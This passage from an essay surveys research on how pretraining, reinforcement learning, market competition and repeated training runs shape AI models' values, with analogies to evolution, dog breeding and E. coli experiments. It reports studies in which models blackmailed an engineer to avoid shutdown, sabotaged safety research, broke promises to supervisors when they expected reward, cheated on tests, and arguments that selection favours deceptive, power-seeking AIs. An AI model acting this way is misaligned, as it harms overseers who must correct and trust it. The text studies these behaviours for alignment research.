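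Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they were able to do better work. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid. The aversions that guided behaviour may therefore have come from post-training, while the detailed rankings of countries, animals and policies mostly described how the models answered questions.

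*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes that a model has a distribution of preferences that shifts with the context and with how the model reasons, rather than a single fixed set. This fits the evidence better than a stable ranking or pure noise does. On this view, a choice that a model makes in nearly every context is fully a value, while one that disappears when a neutral answer is available is barely a value.

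### Whose values?

Human text comes from people who disagree, so a model could be close to some of them and far from others. Khan and colleagues recount that early studies found language models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a more complicated pattern when it compared models' portrayals of many countries with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals all clustered near the middle of nearly every scale and differed markedly from the surveys.

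Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries. They also told models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with prompts tuned on real survey answers, the models' responses were on average about twice as far from people's as different countries' responses were from one another. At least on these surveys, a person from another country was a better guide to a population's opinions than a model imitating it.

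Disagreement in the training text may also make a model less consistent. On Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, models that answered without reasoning kept the right order about 40 per cent of the time for religion and personal freedom, and 68 per cent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disputes in their training data. If so, pretraining constrains a model's values most on questions where human writers agree.

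### Teaching values through advice and stories

The strongest evidence that developers can use what a model has learned from text comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different kinds of conversation and measured how often it still misbehaved.

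| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The AI behaves well and reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the test the AI had to act by itself. Training on this advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on close copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The quality of the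 reasoning evidently mattered more than how closely the situation resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came largely from pretraining. Earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model that had to act by itself may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. In one sabotage test, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

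They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well, none of it aimed at the test dilemmas. Training on a large set of these texts, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about everyday matters such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, and combining the documents with good examples of advice worked better still.

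These results fit the idea that a model has a character whose traits carry over between situations. They are hard to explain if its good behaviour consists only of separate patterns for separate situations, because advice about a user's copyright dispute has little in common with a decision about whether to blackmail an engineer, apart from the principles that apply to both. The results are roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment.

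These results don't refute the actor argument, because a network could learn to play a better part. One finding gives the argument some support. After the training on documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so the character and whatever answers to "you" had not fully merged. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues also concede that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

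### How near text brings a model

A species that evolved on another planet might have parents, rivals and something like pain, but it would have no reason to share our concepts of a promise, a white lie or a fair trial. A language model has learned these concepts from human examples. Its concepts are therefore probably closer to ours than an alien's would be, although the alien might be more like us in having a body to protect and needing companions.

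Shared concepts make human values much easier to specify. Suppose that describing a conscientious professional from scratch would take 10,000 bits. If a pretrained model can already play 1,000 characters and this is one of them, about 10 bits are enough to select it. Selecting a swindler from the same 1,000 also takes about 10 bits. Pretraining therefore makes both good and bad values easy to reach, and the experiments with insecure code show how little extra training it can take to move a model from one to the other.

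A system that has never learned from human data lacks this tie to human concepts. The simulated cheetah that slid along on its back had no concept of running as people understand it, and a few examples of good advice could not have invoked one. Developers would have to build such a system's concepts through its rewards, or hope that its environment produced them.

Human text constrains a language model's values least in situations that no human has faced. People have written about promises for thousands of years, but no one has had to decide whether to let a company retrain or replace them like a piece of software. In many stories about machines in that position, the machines fight back. Kutasov and colleagues could supply better stories, but in doing so they chose the values themselves instead of taking them from existing human writing.

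## How reward after pretraining changes a model's values

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model writes itself, rather than giving it examples to copy, as stories and advice do. Developers are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for this stage.

### One round of training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes one round of GRPO, a widely used training method. Developers draw a batch of prompts, and the model writes several answers to each. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores every answer. The training program then compares each score with the average for that prompt and adjusts the model's weights accordingly.

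Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ + η Σ A ∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the model gives to answer a, and A is how far that answer's score lies above or below the average. The sign is now a plus because training climbs towards a higher reward instead of descending towards a lower loss. The step favours a right answer as a whole, including any sentences that did nothing to make it right.

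Like natural selection, training by reward acts on outcomes and needs variation. A right answer gets the same reward whether it came from careful working or a lucky guess. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward can act only on the motives a model tries out. If a model flatters in every answer, for example, its trainers have no candid answer to reward.

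Unlike natural selection, a gradient step changes weights that all answers share, so it also affects answers that nobody sampled. It can also give habits that are common after pretraining a larger advantage than they would have under selection. Suppose a model uses one successful strategy 18 per cent of the time, an equally successful one 2 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Under natural selection, both would grow in proportion, so their ratio would stay at nine to one on average. In a simplified case where each strategy has its own adjustable number, the gradient raises the first number nine times as fast because the model tries that strategy nine times as often, so the ratio widens. The research group Geodesic studies such "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a toy model of how a system's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.

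### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait, also applies to this kind of training. Soubki and colleagues treat every possible pair of prompt and answer as a member of a population. If s is an answer's score for some trait and ω is its new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

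The equation's second term, which measures changes between parent and offspring, is zero here because how flattering an answer is doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are right and flattering, 20 per cent right and plain, 10 per cent wrong and flattering, and 40 per cent wrong and plain. If one round of training multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8, the share of flattering answers rises from 40 to 44 per cent, even though the grader checked only whether answers were right. If training continued until every answer was right, that share would reach 60 per cent, the same as it originally was among right answers.

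Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on choosing the correct option. In runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely tracked this change.

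The suggestions were useful, however, because on questions with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time scores 50 per cent, while guessing scores 25. The models had learned a proxy that earned reward, much as animals evolved a taste for food. A separate simulation, without a language model, included a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones.

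### Breeders and their dogs

Because developers choose the tasks and the scores, some people compare this training to selective breeding rather than wild selection. Their main example is dogs, which have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression.

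Developers have an advantage over dog breeders because a pretrained model already has a concept of what people want from a companion, and nothing in a dog's genome represents this. Developers can also reward behaviour that would never have helped an animal in the wild, just as breeders produced teacup-sized dogs.

Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich make a similar case about domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. People decide which dogs breed, and often kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete at best. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

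A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing, as people have bred some dogs for fighting. People can also reward the wrong behavior by accident. If they give higher scores to answers they enjoy, training may teach a model to confirm a troubled user's delusions. Even developers with complete control over the reward may not know what to reward. *Reward Function Design* leaves open which rewards, if any, would produce AI agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, though it takes human social instincts as a sign that such rewards exist.

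The comparison with dogs is also of little help in predicting what a very capable system would do. Even people who find dogs reassuring concede that a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with others who loved it and played with it more. A small amount of training on insecure code also made GPT-4o malicious on many subjects, while a few rewards for one bad trick do not usually make a dog vicious in general.

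The most important difference between breeding dogs and training a language model is that a dog doesn't know what its breeder is selecting for, while a model can read about its own training and behave well because it expects a good score. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfish aims from the people choosing which systems to keep. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to build up selfishness gradually, the deception would also have to escape notice over many generations of AI. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will evolve to be selfish, but it doesn't address the desire for a high score, which could grow within a single training run and needs no concern for survival.

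### Siding with the grader

Training an AI with reward does not automatically make it want reward. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. If an AI has never earned reward by thinking about reward, training has not strengthened such thoughts. By the same reasoning, breeding dogs for friendliness can make them like people without making them want to be bred.

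A model can start thinking about its grader, though, and researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to measure how much this matters. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they trained models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy of a model learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that the company's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure, as their shorter account *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) defines it, is

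grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the grader opposes it

A single copy would not be enough. It might adopt the style just because the documents had drawn attention to it, or because it inferred that users wanted the style too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

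Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often two versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

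Reinforcement learning had made the late version's honesty depend far more on the score it expected. When it believed that honesty scored well, it was the more honest of the two versions. In the terms of the first section, it had become more faithful to its reward and therefore less trustworthy.

The researchers checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. Three models had each been trained to please a different authority: the user, the grader or the company's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model to cheat on tests. That model's gap in coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 before the training. A second model trained to cheat changed far less.

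The method can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further retraining. We also learn little from it about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the tasks, the amount of training or the model's abilities, and two model families are too few to tell which.

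### When cheating changes the character

Reward hacking, such as the simulated cheetah's sliding, is different from reward-seeking. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if the grader is strict.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, in some cases sabotaging safety research. This resembles the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, except that this model learned to cheat from reward instead of from examples.

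The researchers reduced the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and earned reward for it, but the cheating no longer went against its instructions. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how it understands the rewarded act. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still apply what they learned in undesirable ways.

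### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework tracks how often a model shows a trait and the separate training pressures that raise or lower that rate. It predicts that if the amount of computing power stays fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Aiming for whatever the grader rewards can work in every kind of task, so it can be reinforced across more of the training than a strategy that works in only one kind.

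Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, split equally among several kinds of task. Rounds on each kind reinforce a trick specific to that kind, and every round reinforces reward-seeking. Each reinforcement multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.01, and reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than any one trick.

| Kinds of task | Rounds that strengthen each trick | Final odds of reward-seeking against a trick |
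|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 8 to 1 |

An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the same conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to dominate, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes was nearly straight.

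Sincerely trying to do what users want also works in every kind of task, so varied training should favour that motive over narrow tricks too. Sincerity and reward-seeking earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong. Suppose the grader rewards something users don't want in 2 per cent of rounds, and each of those rounds raises the odds of reward-seeking against sincerity by the same 1 per cent. In 1,000 rounds, this happens 20 times and raises the odds by about 22 per cent. In 100,000 rounds, it happens 2,000 times and multiplies the odds more than 400 million times. Small flaws in grading might therefore matter much more in long training runs than in short ones.

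Developers could fix the program that ignored the coin by moving the coin in a few episodes, but reward-seeking has no equally simple fix. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on any new task they add, so adding tasks does not penalise its motive. Better grading would remove the extra reward a model gets for seeking reward, but a model that already sought reward would still earn full marks.

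Wanting reward is also only one of several motives that could do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups it with other simple motives that lead a model to do whatever training favours. Redwood thinks it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can let a model with good motives score almost as well.

### How far good training spreads

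Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. Across more than 50 other tests, the model did better on most of them than one that had received the same amount of training without this focus.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it for 100 rounds, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The model behaved better on subjects not covered in training and became more resistant to prompts meant to make it play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the artificial training data was not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room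 to improve.

Practice inside companies seems less encouraging. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. This is compatible with the successes, which show only that good conduct can spread widely. The Kutasov experiments, also at Anthropic, produced both good and poor generalization, since training on advice to users helped much more than training on close copies of the test.

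Good test results also leave the model's motive unclear. A model might tell the truth in 50 tests because it values truth, or because it has learned that graders prefer the truth. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train a copy of a truthful model to believe that graders now prefer comforting falsehoods, then check whether it still tells the truth.

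### Markets as breeders

Companies copy, sell and build on some trained models and retire others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is natural selection too, because AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions: they differ, developers carry features over from one system to the next, and some systems spread more than others.

Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to favour selfishness. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. Competitors then copy the more successful agent or fall behind. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves, even if some developers build altruistic ones.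 AI generations might eventually take minutes, so selection could change AIs quickly.

The strength of this pressure depends on what happens to the agents that get caught. Suppose 1 per cent of companies use the unscrupulous agent, and it spreads 5 per cent faster than the honest one each round of competition. After 100 rounds, its share is about 57 per cent. If regulators or customers eliminate 1 per cent of unscrupulous agents every round, that share is about 33 per cent instead. If they eliminate 5 per cent, the share slowly declines. Having more options helps an agent only while the expected penalty for using them is smaller than the gain.

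Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are so broad that dog breeding meets them, but Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will be selfish comes from blind selection in the wild. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, lineages stay largely separate and change in small, undirected steps. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, redesign whole systems at once and can partly foresee the effects of a change. They can also look for selfish or deceitful systems and discard them. Even an AI that redesigned itself would choose its changes with foresight, so it would not have to evolve as a wild animal does.

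This objection defeats the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless. Hendrycks's point about law-breaking agents requires only that companies prefer agents that make more money, and foresight doesn't prevent harm if the people who have it share that preference.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Similarly, domesticated animals that escape and breed freely go feral, and natural selection acts on them again.

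Selection in today's AI market falls somewhere between planned breeding and natural selection. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders kept the animals they liked best and changed the breed without meaning to. Customers can change AI in the same way. If people keep paying for the assistant that agrees with them, companies will sell more agreeable assistants, even if no customer or developer decided that assistants should value agreement over truth.

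## What happens when each process is run again

The most direct way to measure the spread of minds a process produces is to repeat the process and compare the results. An ideal test for values would run it many times independently under the same conditions, then put the resulting minds in situations none of them had met before. New situations are needed because minds that succeeded under the same conditions will behave much alike in those conditions, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

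The test would also need many runs. If ten runs all produced honest minds, the true chance of a dishonest one could still be as high as 26 per cent, since at that rate ten runs in a row would all produce honest minds about 5 per cent of the time. A hundred honest results would lower that limit to about 3 per cent.

Nobody can rerun the evolution of an animal mind, and training a leading AI model a hundred times would cost far too much. The evidence comes instead from bacteria, species that evolved separately, and neural networks, most of them fairly small.

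### Twelve populations of bacteria

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes an experiment that Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Their ancestors were identical except for a genetic marker with no effect on fitness. The bacteria live in flasks with a small amount of glucose, and every day the laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask.

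Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than its ancestor, but two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. Their genes also changed in similar ways. Among populations with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes. The populations rarely shared the same mutation, so selection repeatedly improved the same parts of the cell through slightly different changes.

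The flasks also contain citrate, a possible second food, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on it. None of the other eleven had done so after 66,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes how researchers used frozen samples to restart the population that had evolved to feed on citrate from 16 points in its past, replaying its evolution thousands of times. Citrate feeding evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had made it possible, or at least much more likely.

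*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* explains why the change is so rare. A single mutation can give a bacterium a weak ability to use citrate, but its descendants must survive long enough to acquire a second mutation that makes the ability really useful. Early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose were so valuable that bacteria without them soon died out. The first steps towards using citrate could succeed only after this competition had eased, and only in bacteria whose other mutations made a weak ability beneficial.

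If a trait like this had a one-in-twelve chance of appearing in each run, ten runs would miss it about 42 per cent of the time. A small set of runs can therefore all match and still miss a rare but important exception.

Most of the twelve populations have very similar fitness on glucose, but their fitness varies considerably on other foods, a difference that bears more directly on values. Blount and colleagues report that this pattern is common in such experiments. Selection has acted on the bacteria only in the flask, so their performance elsewhere depends partly on chance.

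### How deep the differences go

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from the distant past, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, thinks evolution does repeat itself, because the world contains a limited number of niches, each with a limited number of good solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean.

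Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species to test each view. Populations that started out the same usually changed in the same direction. They matched best in overall fitness and less well in the traits and genes behind it. There were exceptions, such as an experiment in which five populations of algae responded to extra carbon dioxide in two very different ways.

Other experiments started with populations that already differed. Researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations, which had spent 2,000 generations on glucose, and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. The populations differed greatly in fitness at first, but had become much more alike after another 1,000 generations. Selection can therefore erase some of the effects of history. It erases less when populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

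*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* separated the effects of old genetic differences from those of recent ones. The researchers took four wild strains of *E. coli* and made three new versions of each by adding a beneficial mutation. They then let three copies of each of the 16 strains, original and modified, evolve in each of four environments, for a total of 192 populations. Both the old differences and the added mutations affected how fitness evolved, but only the effects of the added mutations were predictable.

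The same pattern holds in nature, where closely related species evolve similar solutions more often than distant relatives do. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live inside wood. The woodpecker hammers into the wood with its beak and pulls the grubs out with a long tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Their methods differ because selection modified the body parts that each animal's ancestors already had.

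Biologists cannot easily say how often evolution repeats itself, because they usually notice only the cases where it did. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar circumstances without evolving them. Blount and colleagues point out that one could just as easily list animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, octopuses and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives).

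In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that rerunning evolution from about the level of a jellyfish would almost certainly not produce the same love and friendship. The experiments with bacteria give this some support, because such a rerun would leave hundreds of millions of years for differences to build up. But a second history could differ from ours in nearly every detail and still produce some animals that were attached to their companions, and the experiments don't show how likely that is.

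### Brains that evolved apart

Birds and mammals provide a better test, since their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and had a much simpler brain than a crow or a chimpanzee. Crows make tools, remember where they have hidden food and plan for later needs, as some mammals do. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. They found that circuits with similar functions in birds and mammals grow from neurons that form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain. This suggests that the two groups evolved their more advanced sensory circuits separately.

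Birds and mammals evolved similar abilities separately, but partly from the same inherited cell types. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that the two groups still share most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other cells' activity. Many of their excitatory neurons, which pass activity on, have diverged.

Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Their ancestors split from ours roughly 600 million years ago, when both were probably small worm-like animals. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and can learn to navigate a maze, open a jar to reach a crab, and tell one keeper from another. Blount and colleagues are right that the octopus as a whole animal is unique, but other animals share its capacity for flexible learning.

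An octopus's social life has little in common with a crow's. Crows form lasting pairs, and in some species older offspring help feed the next brood. Most octopuses live alone, and some eat one another. A mother octopus usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she does not raise her young. If intelligence alone produced friendship, we would expect much more of it among octopuses.

Some social motives recur, but they depend on how a species lives rather than how clever it is. About nine in ten bird species breed in pairs, compared with fewer than one in ten mammal species. Both bird parents can warm eggs and carry food, whereas only a mammal mother can produce milk. Killing a rival's young, as lions do, has also evolved repeatedly. There is no similar record for lasting kindness towards outsiders. However, only a few lineages have evolved large, flexible brains, so the absence of such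 kindness in one of them is weak evidence of how often it would appear in a hundred such lineages.

### The same training with a different seed

Repeating a training run is much easier, at least for a small model. Engineers change the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and keep everything else the same.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentences of the kind used in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

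The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that mostly checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. On examples like this, the copies scored anywhere from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The shortcut worked well enough in training that copies that relied on it more did about as well there as copies that relied on it less.

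However, the copies did not always differ on unfamiliar sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested six broad categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five. Their agreement didn't mean they were right, since a hundred copies can all make the same mistake.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in image recognition, medicine and language. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

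A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate but still varied between runs. The standard deviation of its accuracy rose from 0.09 points on ordinary photographs to 1.9 on images with altered contrast. Ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this problem from training that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose people consistently give higher ratings to flattery. Ten assistants trained on those ratings would probably all flatter, so rerunning the training wouldn't expose the fault. If the ratings never distinguish flattery from sincere praise, some assistants might flatter while others don't, and rerunning the training could reveal that the data left the choice open.

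### What newer models show

BERT is old and small by current standards. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied fifty complete pretraining runs of more modern language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Training generally went very similarly across seeds, though a few runs were outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of some of these runs token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The runs became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they learned to use context. Later, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest never did. All of the runs kept improving at predicting text throughout, so runs can get better at predicting human writing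 even as their predictions become less alike.

The models agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), and on rare words they disagreed more after training than before. This matters because values show up mainly in content words. In the story about the lost wallet, two models could agree on almost all the grammar and still disagree on whether the finder "returned" it or "kept" it. The trend with size is encouraging for anyone who wants predictable models, but even the largest model tested was tiny compared with a current chatbot.

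Models that make similar predictions can also differ in ways that appear only after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, so they had to form an internal map from the statements. Their final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another.

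Yang and Park then taught every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and most models learned to answer questions of this kind well. When test questions mixed the two groups, the best model got 50 per cent right and the worst 7 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30 per cent. Changing the seed for this second stage usually mattered much less than changing it for pretraining.

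The difference came from the internal maps. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal activity, the models' scores rose to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to copy its outputs left them at about 7 per cent. The researchers found that copying internal activity had a similar effect in language models with 160 million and 410 million weights. By analogy, two models that seem equally decent after pretraining might respond differently to the same safety training, though nobody has shown this for values.

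Seeds still matter in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers further trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Test results varied more between seeds than between any of the datasets or training recipes they tried. But across three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length. The habits that training directly targeted therefore varied less between seeds than overall performance did.

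The closest thing to a test of values comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers, and varied how much of the training data reflected each group. They then scored the models by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count how often the model gives the majority answer of each group. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with both equally. After one stage of training on questions about politics, copies of an 8-billion-weight model scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture of opinions. On questions that the training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the group they had heard more from, though less strongly.

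Liu and colleagues trained each copy on different data, so the range of scores doesn't show how much copies trained on the same data would differ. In one of their experiments on emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the learning schedule for a single narrow bad habit. They hoped to find a run that learned the habit equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. These tests are limited. Picking an answer in a survey is very different from deciding whether to deceive someone, and a value that training targets directly should vary less than one it doesn't target.

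Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment much like moving bacteria from glucose to maltose. They took models that already favoured one party and trained them further on a balanced mixture. Training the models to imitate sample answers removed the old preference almost regardless of its strength. But when they learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they stayed close to where they had started. So with some methods, two models with different earlier training can go through the same final stage and keep different values.

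### Similar insides, similar answers, similar values

Training models at different companies is also a kind of repeated run, under more varied conditions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that such models are coming to represent the world in the same way. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found which inputs in a set each network represented most similarly, then measured how much these groupings overlapped.

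Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also represented captions more like the way better vision models represented the matching pictures. The researchers suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models have fewer ways to differ as they become more general. They named the idea after Plato because they think the models are approaching a single picture of the reality behind text and images.

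*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this similarity came from the way researchers measured it. Several common measures give higher scores to wider networks, even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, so some will match fairly well by chance.

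Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and measuring how much similarity remained. For nearest neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is

k / (n − 1)

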